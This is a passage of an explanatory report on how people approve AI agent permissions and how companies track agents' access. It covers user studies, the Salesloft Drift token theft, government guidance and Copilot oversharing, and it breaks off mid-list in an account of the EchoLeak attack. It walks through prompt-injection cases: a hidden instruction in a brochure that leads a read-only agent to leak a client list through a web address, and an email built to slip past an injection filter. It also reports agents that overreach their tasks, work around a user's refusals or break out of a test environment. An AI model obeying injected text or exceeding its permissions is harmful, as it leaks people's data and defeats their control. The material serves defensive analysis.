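AC4A and MiniScope can enforce a limit precisely, but a person still has to approve it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how software practitioners make such decisions when working with agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then turned the recurring answers into a survey that 115 practitioners completed. Eight had not noticed agents asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the questions about permissions.

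### Confidence and doubt

Of the 115 respondents, 73.0% (84 people) believed they fully understood what their agents did, and another 24.3% claimed partial understanding. Yet 62.6% (72 people) had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, so at least 41 people had such doubts despite believing they fully understood their agents. These answers don't necessarily conflict. One respondent understood the technical set-up but sometimes stepped in because they doubted the agent's account of its work.

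In the interviews, people were most confident about what they could see. One said they understood "only observable things". Most survey respondents checked an agent's work afterwards, with 73.9% reviewing its changes and 67.0% looking at its logs and reasoning traces, which are the agent's running account of its steps. Reviewing changes shows what an agent wrote but not what it read, because reading a file doesn't change it. Only 26.2% of the 107 watched which files the agent opened.

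Salerno and colleagues caution that people usually overrate their own understanding. A likely reason is that they can't account for what they never noticed. If an agent opens a file of passwords and the user doesn't notice, the user stays just as confident. The interviewees, who had to explain their answers, were less sure than the survey respondents, and almost half described partial understanding or none. That difference could also come from the small number of interviews or the survey's fixed answers. A direct test would be to ask users what their agent had done and compare their answers with its log.

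### How closely practitioners read requests

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. Respondents could choose several answers, and 33.6% said they skimmed requests while 20.6% approved them by default. In a separate question, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were reporting their own lapses. One interviewee said "I stopped caring" when describing the repeated requests, despite having worried about permissions at first.

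Practitioners sensibly give more scrutiny to requests that look risky, which works as long as the dangerous ones are recognizable. Of the respondents, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests.

Refusing a request may not prevent what the user meant to forbid, either. One interviewee, who was using Codex to fix a fault, refused several of its requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need one way to forbid a single action, such as reading a password file, and another to forbid every approach that requires the password.

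These practitioners are an imperfect guide to people like Matt Robb, who chose "Allow Always" for his Marketplace messages. Nine in ten had at least three years' experience in IT. They can recognise a risky command, run an agent in an isolated environment and recover lost code from Git, which a newcomer usually can't do. But practitioners also face many more prompts, which may have made them less attentive, and a layperson may find it easier to judge a request to send a message than a request to run a command. The sample also came partly from online groups about AI agents, so it may over-represent people with strong views.

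### Why read-only access can be enough for theft

Almost all of the 107 respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds of permission. This makes sense if the main worry is damage, since an agent with read-only access could not have deleted PocketOS's database or Summer Yue's emails. But read-only access doesn't prevent theft, because data can be stolen by copying it.

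Suppose the owner of the garden-design firm gives an agent read-only access to the shared folder and lets it open web pages. The theft could go as follows:

1. A stranger emails a brochure containing an instruction to the agent, and an employee saves it in the folder.
2. The agent reads the brochure while looking for a supplier's prices, and treats the instruction as part of its task.
3. It opens the client list, which its permission allows.
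4. It requests a page from the stranger's server, with the clients' names and addresses in the web address.

The read-only permission has worked correctly, and the folder is unchanged. But the theft depends on all three of Willison's conditions, and making the folder read-only removes none of them.

Of the respondents, 61.7% would never grant agents access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never grant access to email or other personal information. At least 64 of the 107 therefore both preferred read-only access and ruled out sensitive data. This rule is sound, but users can follow it only if they know where the sensitive data is, including any forgotten keys like the one at PocketOS.

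Practitioners also considered whether they could undo an action, which helps explain why 69.2% were less likely to allow an agent to delete files. By that standard, reading files can be a more serious risk than deleting them, because the garden firm can restore a deleted client list from a backup but can't undo its disclosure to a stranger.

### What people outside software approved

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. No attacker instructed the agent, and no real money or data was at stake.

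Yan compared three ways of deciding which actions to allow. In the first group, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions and passed ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 participants. The 35 people in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each overreaching action, the table gives the share of prompts that participants approved. The third group's figures cover only people whose rule was "ask".

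| Overreaching action | Decided every action | Model passed on some actions | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
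| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Across the three groups, participants approved 371 of the 791 overreaching actions (47%). Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had approved 96% of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, even if the participant would have welcomed it. Nearly everyone allowed the call to the airport, perhaps because they found it helpful. The approvals to read bank transactions and private messages are harder to explain that way. In the first group, 12 of 34 people let the agent read the bank transactions, 12 let it read the private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete the timesheet.

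The people who set rules blocked the least overreach, 40%, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. Only the gap with the first group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Selection may explain part of that high approval rate, because people who chose "never" saw no prompts to refuse. But it can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the 40% also counts the actions that "never" rules stopped.

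"Never" would have worked especially well for private information, because none of the necessary actions required it. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never". The other 25 allowed 36 of 50 attempts to read private data, either at a prompt or through an "allow" rule. They couldn't have known in advance that the day's tasks wouldn't need this data, so "ask" must have seemed the cautious choice. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, including the group that blocked the least.

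### What a 93% approval rate means

Salerno and colleagues report that users approve 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, citing Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic says constant clicking causes *approval fatigue*, where people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many people take the 93% as proof that users no longer read the prompts.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default settings require approval for every file write and every shell command. Most of these requests are probably ordinary steps in work the user asked for, which a careful user would also approve. Yan's first group approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones. If only one prompt in fifty had involved overreach, the same people would have approved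 93% of all prompts while still refusing most of the overreach. To measure carelessness, researchers need to know how often people approve requests they should refuse.

The ways users avoid permission prompts are better evidence that they find them tiresome. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users have either bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

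One click can approve far more than the user had in mind. A standing approval for all Python commands, for example, lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. Anthropic suspends rules this broad in auto mode, where a model reviews actions in the user's place. The company says auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles permission prompts, citing its own and third-party research. It also has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption.

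### When people misread the request

Approval means little if the user doesn't recognise what the agent is asking for. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. None had used an agent before, though most used chatbots often. In one-hour video sessions, each participant tried two of three tasks while thinking aloud: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

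When Operator needed access to Google Slides, it asked users to "Take Over" the browser and sign in. One participant thought they were being asked to make the slides and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Operator only needed them to sign in, which would give it a working session in their Google account. Another participant understood this and didn't want to hand over the account.

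Participants also had trouble following the agents' work. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot, and many participants didn't notice when something failed. Detailed logs didn't solve the problem, because the important steps were buried in long, uniform text. Shome and colleagues were studying usability rather than permissions, so they didn't measure how often people granted too much access. Most participants still liked the agents, so satisfaction is a poor sign that someone knows what an agent is doing.

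For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experienced users of AI agents, 11 of whom had a postgraduate degree. Even these users were often unsure what data an agent collected or where it went. The researchers then designed a tool, also called PrivWeb, with a display to make an agent's data use easier to follow. It runs a language model on the user's own computer to find private information on a web page and hide it from the agent. For highly sensitive items, such as financial details and email addresses, it pauses the agent until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny". It highlights less sensitive items without interrupting.

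Fourteen people, only two of them from computing, tried three versions of the tool: the full version, one with notices but no control, and one with neither. Thirteen preferred the full version. It did not measurably increase mental effort, while notices without control caused more frustration. One participant said of these, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." People often ignored or misunderstood notices that contained code or raw web addresses, but plain labels helped them decide quickly.

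The trial measured how protected people felt, not whether they made good choices. In a separate technical test, the model's average accuracy in detecting private information was 75.4%, so a page without highlights could still contain some. Users could hide anything the model had missed by clicking on it, but they seldom did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users found constant checking tiring and assumed the agent needed the information.

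### Predicting the user's answer

Software could also learn a user's preferences and answer permission requests for them. In a study using invented scenarios, Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel-booking service or a bank, and could choose to share always, share once, refuse once or never share. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need. The study opened with questions about privacy, and each permission question carried a warning that the assistant might collect unnecessary data.

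Still, 97.0% of participants shared at least some data that the task didn't need. They shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and 37.5% of the time when they correctly saw that it wasn't. They were more careful with some kinds of data, and withheld Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases where the task did need them.

Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict these choices. It gives a language model examples of a person's earlier decisions and combines the result with the choices of similar people. Its predictions matched participants' answers 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time for high-confidence predictions. Without any history for a person, accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier queries improved accuracy by 10.8%.

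These figures measure agreement with what people chose, not whether the choice was wise. If someone regularly gives their home address to tools that don't need it, a perfect predictor will do the same. Salerno and colleagues also object that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline, so a system that learns from them could adopt inattentive approvals as lasting policy.

Wrongly sharing data can also do more harm than wrongly refusing to share it. A wrong refusal may mean the user has to answer one more question, but a passport number can't be taken back once it is shared. A cautious version could refuse automatically when it predicts the user would refuse, and leave any decision to share to the user. That would save fewer prompts than automating both decisions, because participants shared far more often than they refused.

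### Better displays or fewer questions

Two studies support better displays. Wu and colleagues found that people judged requests more accurately when they knew what the task needed, and people in the PrivWeb trial used labels they could read. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show users whether they can undo an action. For a request to read data, a useful prompt would also show whether the agent has read a stranger's text and whether it can send anything out.

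But Yan's prompts already described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and people still approved many they hadn't asked for. The prompts did not flag actions outside the task. In the second group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, but with only a neutral description. A note such as "you didn't ask for this" might have changed some answers. But it would have been wrong for three of the ten actions the model referred, and people learn to ignore warnings that are often false.

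A better display also demands attention, and 42.1% of surveyed practitioners said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. This is a reason to ask users for approval less often. Yan's experiment showed no sign that fewer prompts improve people's choices, since the second group saw ten prompts instead of 18 and approved slightly more of the overreach. But the first group spent less than two and a half minutes on all its decisions, which is too short to test fatigue that builds up over months.

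When an agent asks the user less often, its safety depends on what makes the decisions instead. A fixed refusal is the most dependable choice for access that a task rarely needs, as "never" would have been for private data in Yan's experiment. It doesn't depend on the user's attention or a model's judgement, though it will sometimes block something useful. An owner who sets fixed limits for such access sees fewer prompts and has more reason to read those that remain. The evidence therefore favours removing questions first and then improving the rest, as long as the software doesn't remove them by treating every past click as consent.

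Yan also suggests a countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action before the agent takes it. This would suit a deletion the user can undo, such as one covered by Railway's 48-hour delay, but not an agent's request to read private messages if it can send them elsewhere.

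## Agents that employees build with their own accounts

Employees can build agents that their colleagues also use, whereas each agent in Yan's experiment worked only for the person supervising it. Building one often requires no code, because project trackers, customer databases and automation services now include tools for this. Some of these platforms give each agent its own account. However, an agent often runs on the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who set it up, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it*, which summarises a report by the security company Nudge Security. Such an agent does not appear on the company's list of users.

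### One agent from creation to neglect

Nudge gives the example of a sales manager who builds an agent in a customer database, where the agent can reach whatever she can. The details below are invented, but they fit how Nudge and others describe such agents.

In March the manager builds an agent to answer questions about deals and clicks "allow" to connect it to her mailbox. The agent has no identity of its own, so it adds no new entry to her employer's identity system, which checks staff logins and controls which services each person can open. Security software on her laptop doesn't detect the agent either, because the agent runs on the database vendor's servers. Her emails pass directly between two cloud services and never cross the company's network, where monitoring tools could have inspected them.

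She then shares the agent with her team. One salesman can open only his own customers' records. He asks the agent which customers got the biggest discounts last year, and it searches the whole database with the manager's access and tells him. His permissions haven't changed, and he may not realise that he has got round them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls this pattern a *confused deputy*. A person with few privileges gets a trusted program with more privileges to do something the person couldn't do directly.

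A platform can prevent this by checking the permissions of whoever asks the question, as well as those of the agent's creator. The check is harder when an answer combines many records. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether the user may see the result, but they leave the question open.

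In September the manager moves to the purchasing department. The identity system records her new role, but Nudge warns that an agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes jobs. If the agent depends on her current permissions, it may stop working, and somebody will notice, but if it has a separate key, it can keep running as before. By the following spring her old team has switched to another tool. Nobody deletes the agent, because she has left and its users never thought of it as theirs.

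The table shows the likely records at each step, although platforms differ.

| Step | Identity system | Database log | Agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager builds the agent | Her existing account | Activity under her name | The agent's settings and connections |
| The salesman asks about other people's customers | His unchanged permissions | A search under her name | A run of the agent, and perhaps who started it |
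| She changes jobs | Her new role | Further searches under her name | The same settings and connections |
| The team stops using the agent | Nothing new | Nothing new | The date of the last run |

If someone investigates the salesman's search, the database log will point to the manager. To find the salesman, the investigator needs the platform's record of who started each run, if the platform keeps one. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* covers a survey by Delinea, which sells access-management software. Only 36% of the IT staff who answered could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. Even that trace would lead to the manager, who authorised the access, rather than to the salesman who asked the question.

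### What companies believe and what they find

Many companies are confident that they know about their agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) presents a survey that the industry body ran with Token Security. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) compares the views of executives and office workers. Atwell (2026) reports on technical staff in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*.

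| Survey | Who answered | Confidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Organisations (the summary gives no number) | 68% claimed high visibility into AI agents and autonomous workflows | 82% had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT had not known about |
| Okta | 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries, March 2026 | 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools | 52% of workers had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval |
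| Atwell | 1,000 full-time staff at US firms with at least 250 employees, half in IT or security and half developers, May–June 2026 | Some called their company's approach to agents "highly secure" | 50% of those who did so reported gaps in seeing which agents use credentials |

If the Cloud Security Alliance's two percentages cover the same organisations, at least half of them claimed high visibility and had also discovered something they hadn't known about. Both answers can be true, because a company that searches carefully will find more, and one surprise in a year doesn't mean it misses most of its agents. "Workflow" is also a broad term that could cover an ordinary script. The 82% is therefore stronger evidence that companies find out about agents late than that their confidence is baseless. A better test would compare a company's own list of agents with an outside search on the same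 day.

Okta's gap is harder to interpret, because it compares different people answering different questions. An executive may be able to see a tool that nobody approved, and the workers and executives may not work for the same companies. All the workers had used AI in the previous three months, so the 52% doesn't describe office staff in general. That figure also ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States. The workers' reasons are more useful for deciding what a company should change. Using their own accounts was easier for 80%, and 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult, so a stricter process could lead more of them to use unapproved tools.

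Atwell's comparison is the most convincing of the three because the same people gave both answers. Half of those who called their company's approach highly secure also knew of gaps. A third of the IT and security staff said they did not know how many agents or other non-human accounts their company used.

Atwell also reports that 47% of the developers surveyed agreed that they had had an agent "take an unintended action after following instructions embedded in untrusted content", such as a web page or an email. The statement sets no time limit and doesn't mention an attacker, so a developer could truthfully agree if an agent once installed the wrong package because a project's own instructions recommended it. The figure counts developers who had seen this at least once. It doesn't measure how often agents do this, so it doesn't conflict with the strong results of Anthropic's injection test.

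The sponsors of these surveys sell products that address the problems the surveys describe. Token Security and Okta sell tools for managing agents' identities, and 1Password sells tools for managing their credentials. The sponsors also shaped the questions, and their products are easier to sell when a survey finds high confidence alongside hidden agents.

NIST has no such product. Its *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, says that giving agents one's personal or company credentials has quickly become common. This claim is based on public comments and discussions with people in the field, so it supports the surveys' general picture but not their percentages.

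### How many agents are dormant

Nudge and another security company, Arrakis Security, collect data automatically from their customers' systems, so their figures don't depend on what staff remember. Among Nudge's customers with at least one agent, the median company had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Seven agents are few enough to list by hand, but whoever makes the list has to know where to look, because more than half of these companies had agents on two or more platforms.

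Arrakis examined thousands of agents over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of those still switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. The 60-day figure includes some agents that are still in use. For example, an agent that prepares a quarterly report would count as dormant for about the last month of each quarter. The 180-day figure excludes such agents, so it is a better estimate of the share of agents that people have abandoned.

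An abandoned agent can still run if something triggers it. Many agents start when a request arrives at a web address called a webhook. According to Arrakis, about a quarter of the dormant agents, or roughly 19% of all the agents that were switched on, would accept such a request from outside the company without a signature to prove who sent it. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent. An agent that only reruns an old report may be harmless, but one that acts on text in the request would let the sender direct how it uses its stored access.

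Arrakis also found that 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were written into their settings, much like the token at PocketOS.

Arrakis's broadest finding, that 82% of agents had at least one exposure, is less informative because the company counted missing data controls as an exposure. Seventy percent of the agents had a connection that Arrakis classed as sensitive, and 99.4% of those had no verified tool for preventing data loss on it. Missing data controls alone could therefore account for about 70 of the 82 percentage points, and "no verified" control may mean only that Arrakis could not confirm one. Security companies' customers also aren't typical, since some are unusually careful and others may have bought the product after an incident.

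Published tools can make such agents more dangerous. Jacobs reports in *Four in Five Enterprise AI Tools Lack IT Oversight* that the security firm Reco examined 500 agent tools and found that 62% could both read local files and connect to the internet. An agent with such a tool could read private data and send it out. Jacobs says little about how Reco chose the 500, so the share may differ among the tools that companies use.

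### The Salesloft Drift breach

Attackers can also exploit a standing permission if security fails at the company that holds it. The sales-software company Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chat tool for company websites. Businesses connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and each connection gave Drift an OAuth token. In 2025, attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts.

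The attackers needed no passwords, and two-factor login didn't stop them, because Salesforce accepted each token as proof that the customer had already granted access. If the copied records contained passwords or keys, one stolen token could also give the attackers access to other systems, the kind of link that Hammann and colleagues map in their account access graphs.

A customer that checked its own records during the thefts would have seen requests from an application it had approved. The application's name would not have raised suspicion, though unusual volumes of data might have.

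Nudge's report mentions the breach when discussing permissions that remain long after an employee has stopped using a tool. Revoking unused grants would have protected companies that no longer needed Drift, but not those that used it every day, because the attackers could exploit active grants just as easily. Those companies could have reduced the damage by limiting which records Drift could read and by keeping passwords out of their Salesforce records.

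Fisher and Galluzzo recommend short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. They also recommend Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This would not help if the thief also took the key. The attackers used the tokens directly, so the AI model in Drift's chat tool played no part in the theft.

### What governments ask companies to record

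The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, dated May 2026, recommends that companies keep a registry of agents. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and the registry should link that identity to an authorised role. Companies should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running and deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed. This can't work for the sales manager's agent, which uses her credentials. The database can't distinguish its requests from hers, so it would have to block both or neither.

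The guidance also asks for detailed logs of what each agent does:

- the prompts it receives, the tools it calls and the information it retrieves;
- its use of memory, its internal reasoning and its decisions;
- changes to its identity and privileges.

Agents should not be able to alter these logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them. Recording what an agent retrieves would capture activity that few practitioners monitor, since few in the survey by Salerno and colleagues watched which files an agent opened. But the Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that such logs become large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find what matters. A log that includes retrieved customer records also gives thieves another place to steal them from.

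The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026 and plans to replace it with formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice is that companies should give each agent a distinct identity and use short-lived credentials where possible. A named person should be responsible for the agent and able to stop it at once. Companies should also count API keys, OAuth grants and open sessions as part of the agent's "blast radius". A list of these would come close to a record of the agent's reach, though a company would still have to work out which other systems those credentials open.

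CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that companies should be able to attribute actions to a particular system or user. For a shared agent, they need a log that names both the user, to show that the salesman asked for the discounts, and the agent, to show that he obtained them through the manager's access.

It may also be difficult to name a responsible person. In Atwell's survey, 24% of respondents said team or department leaders were accountable for agents in practice, 19% said the person using the agent and 5% said the agent itself. Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that whoever authorised an agent's access should answer for what it does. This would make the sales manager responsible for questions her former colleagues asked after she left the team. Requiring her to hand over or delete the agent when she changed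 jobs would be fairer, but that is only possible if someone has recorded that the agent exists.

NIST has not yet asked companies to do anything. Booth and colleagues want to link an agent's actions to its own identity, and that identity to the user who delegated the access. They also propose tracking where prompts and data come from, so that a system could treat a stranger's email differently from the owner's request. They invited comment on questions including how to make logs tamper-proof. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, still invites comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and describes the demonstration project there as a possibility.

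### Could a five-person firm keep these records?

The joint guidance is intended for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Some of its recommendations, such as staging attacks on the company's own agents or running several independent monitoring systems, require specialists. But Australia also refers smaller users to it. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice for audiences including families and small businesses, which cites the joint guidance on agents that achieve a goal in a way their user did not approve. The notice followed an incident in which an AI assistant booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not reverse the removal.

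The table estimates what the owner of the garden-design firm could manage without security staff.

| Record or control | Could the owner manage it? |
|---|---|
| A list of agents, their purposes and the people responsible | Yes, in a spreadsheet |
| The accounts and services each agent uses | Mostly, if employees go through their connected apps with the owner |
| A separate identity for each agent | Only where the platform offers one |
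| A log of prompts, actions and retrieved information | Only if the vendor keeps one and lets customers read it |
| Continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour | No, unless the firm pays for a service |
| A way to stop each agent | Yes, for the agents on the list, if the owner tests it beforehand |

The spreadsheet is easy to start but hard to keep accurate, because an employee can add an agent in minutes and the firm's existing software may gain agent features that nobody asked for. Reviewing the list every few months, and whenever someone joins, changes roles or leaves, would be a reasonable routine. The sales manager's entry would have shown her name, the database and the mailbox, so her move in September would have prompted someone to transfer or delete the agent.

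Even a complete list of agents would not show the owner everything those agents can reach, as in the earlier example of the firm's filing agent.

The joint guidance offers a simpler option, which is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. New Business, a British site for small firms, also passes on the advice to start small and stick to low-risk tasks. A small firm that used only such agents could get by with few records. But taken literally, the joint guidance excludes the garden firm's agent, because the office mailbox contains clients' addresses and receives password resets. The owner would have to give up the agent that saves the most time or run it without the logs and monitoring that the guidance calls for.

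A compromise is to create a separate mailbox for new enquiries and give the agent access only to that. No other account should use the mailbox for password resets. The agent would still see strangers' names and messages, which are sensitive, but the owner could describe its access much more accurately.

### Is this an old access-control problem?

In TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, the chief marketing officer of the security company Mimecast argues that an agent has an employee's access and whatever limits that employee thought to set. Companies have long treated this as insider risk, he writes, and can apply the access reviews and checklists for departing employees that they already use. Fisher and Galluzzo agree that shared credentials, permanent keys and excessive access have troubled companies for decades. But they think agents also bring new difficulties,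 because an agent may try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected.

A fixed script that used the sales manager's credentials to produce a weekly report would raise many of the same problems as her agent. The log would show her name, the script could keep running after she changed jobs, and somebody would have to remember to remove it. The Salesloft Drift breach didn't depend on an agent either, since the attackers needed only the stolen tokens. Companies can address these problems with remedies they already know, such as separate accounts, expiring credentials and checks when staff leave.

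A script would have changed other parts of the story. The manager might never have written one, whereas the platform let her build an agent without technical help. The script would have given the salesman the same report every week, so he could not have used it to look up discounts. The confused deputy is an old problem in computer security, but with an agent he can cause it by asking an ordinary question. A script that copied emails into the database would also not normally treat a sentence in one of them as an instruction.

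Mimecast's executive cites three incidents from AI companies' security tests, which give his view weaker support. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. In the other two, at Anthropic and Meta, he writes that the models used openings people had left by mistake. He suggests that businesses are more likely to face such mistakes than a breakout. That is plausible, but three laboratory incidents can't show how often such mistakes occur with agents that employees build. He also concedes that existing tools for preventing data loss are designed for people moving files and don't suit the way agents transfer data.

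The familiar remedies also don't solve some of the newer problems. If the company gave the sales agent its own account, its actions would be logged separately from the manager's, and her move would no longer affect its access. But the salesman could still ask it about other people's customers unless the platform checked his permissions for each request. Checking the agent's identity also wouldn't stop it from following instructions in a stranger's email, because it would still be using its own valid account.

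## Microsoft 365 Copilot and a hostile email

The sales manager's agent gave her colleagues access to records they couldn't open themselves. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs, avoids this by using the permissions of the employee it is answering. But those permissions are often broader than anyone remembers. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a stranger could exploit an employee's permissions by emailing that employee. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

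### What Copilot can retrieve

A language model has no built-in information about a company's files, so Copilot uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' account of the flaw, this search covers the employee's mailbox, Teams chats, Office files, the OneDrive file store and the company's SharePoint sites, where teams keep shared documents. The model then writes its answer from the question and the retrieved passages.

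Such searches often work by comparing meanings. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists, and the search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Ravia could only assume that Copilot worked this way, because Microsoft had not published the details. Whatever the method, Copilot chooses the passages, so a question about holiday rules might bring in a staff handbook, an old chat and an email that arrived from outside the company that morning.

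Copilot uses only data "that the user already has permission to access", according to Microsoft's deployment guide. But employees often keep permissions they no longer need. Microsoft uses the term *oversharing* for cases where employees have access to files they don't need for their work, and says most cases are accidental. SharePoint makes such accidents easier because its sharing settings default to the most permissive option, as Microsoft acknowledges in its advice to administrators.

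Suppose the garden-design firm uses Copilot, and two years ago the bookkeeper saved a salary spreadsheet on a site that all five staff can open. Nobody has noticed it. A designer who asks Copilot what the firm spends on labour could get an answer based on her colleagues' pay, even though she has done nothing wrong and Copilot has used only files she has permission to open.

The consultancy EPC Group writes of Copilot, "It adds no access. It removes the friction that hid bad access." Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, makes a similar argument in People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. He says companies built their permission systems for people and relied on the inconvenience of searching to deter the curious, which doesn't work on agents. The layoff plans in the headline come from a comedy sketch. Bargury says his firm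 has seen many real cases of agents revealing information to the wrong employees, but he gives no number, and Zenity sells protection against such leaks.

### What employees and administrators can see

An employee sees Copilot's answer and, normally, references to the documents it used, but not the other documents it could have used. The designer could find the salary spreadsheet by browsing the site or asking the right question, but she would have to suspect it was there.

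An administrator can see much more. A report in SharePoint's admin centre lists every site a given user can access, which is close to the reachable list for that user's shared files. A second report gives a snapshot of permissions across the organisation. Others identify the sites where staff have recently created the most sharing links or shared content with everyone in the company.

The reports on recent sharing cover only the last 28 days, so they would miss the bookkeeper's mistake. The list of the designer's sites would include the shared site, but the owner already knows the designer can open it, and the problem is one file in the wrong place. Microsoft's tools also check for sensitive content with weak protection, and might flag the site if they detected the salaries. In *How SharePoint Advanced Management Impacts Copilot Governance*, a summary of research by the advisory firm Gartner,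 Satterfield (2025) warns that customers may find the tools' level of detail limiting.

Once administrators have identified the problem site, they have two main controls. Restricted Access Control limits a site to members of chosen groups and overrides older permissions and links. Restricted Content Discovery keeps a site's content out of Copilot and company-wide search but leaves its permissions alone, so staff who know where a file is can still open it. Restricted Content Discovery is quicker to justify because it doesn't lock anyone out, but Collab365's *Microsoft ties SharePoint cleanup tools to Copilot and agent readiness* describes it as temporary. It can also take over a week to apply fully on sites with more than 500,000 items.

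These tools come with a Copilot licence, so even the garden-design firm would have them. The owner would still need to know that the admin centre exists and set aside time to use it. Microsoft recommends repeating its general assessment of sites every 30 days.

A control can fail even when it is set correctly. From 21 January 2026, a coding error let Copilot summarise emails marked confidential in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, even where company policy should have excluded them. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* quotes Microsoft's reply that the bug gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". This defence is fair, because the users had written those emails themselves. But an administrator who checked the policy would have seen that it was switched on, even though Copilot was ignoring it. Microsoft began releasing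 a fix in early February.

### The boundaries EchoLeak crossed

The EchoLeak attack started with an email, which could come from any outside address. The researchers made it long and covered many ordinary office subjects so that Copilot could retrieve it even for questions unrelated to the sender. The email had no effect until the recipient asked Copilot such a question. Researchers call the attack *zero-click* because the recipient didn't have to follow a link or approve anything.

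Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public documents. Their account and Ravia's agree on which protections failed:

1. **The filter on incoming text.** Microsoft had trained a classifier to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. It missed this email, which read like a request to the human recipient.
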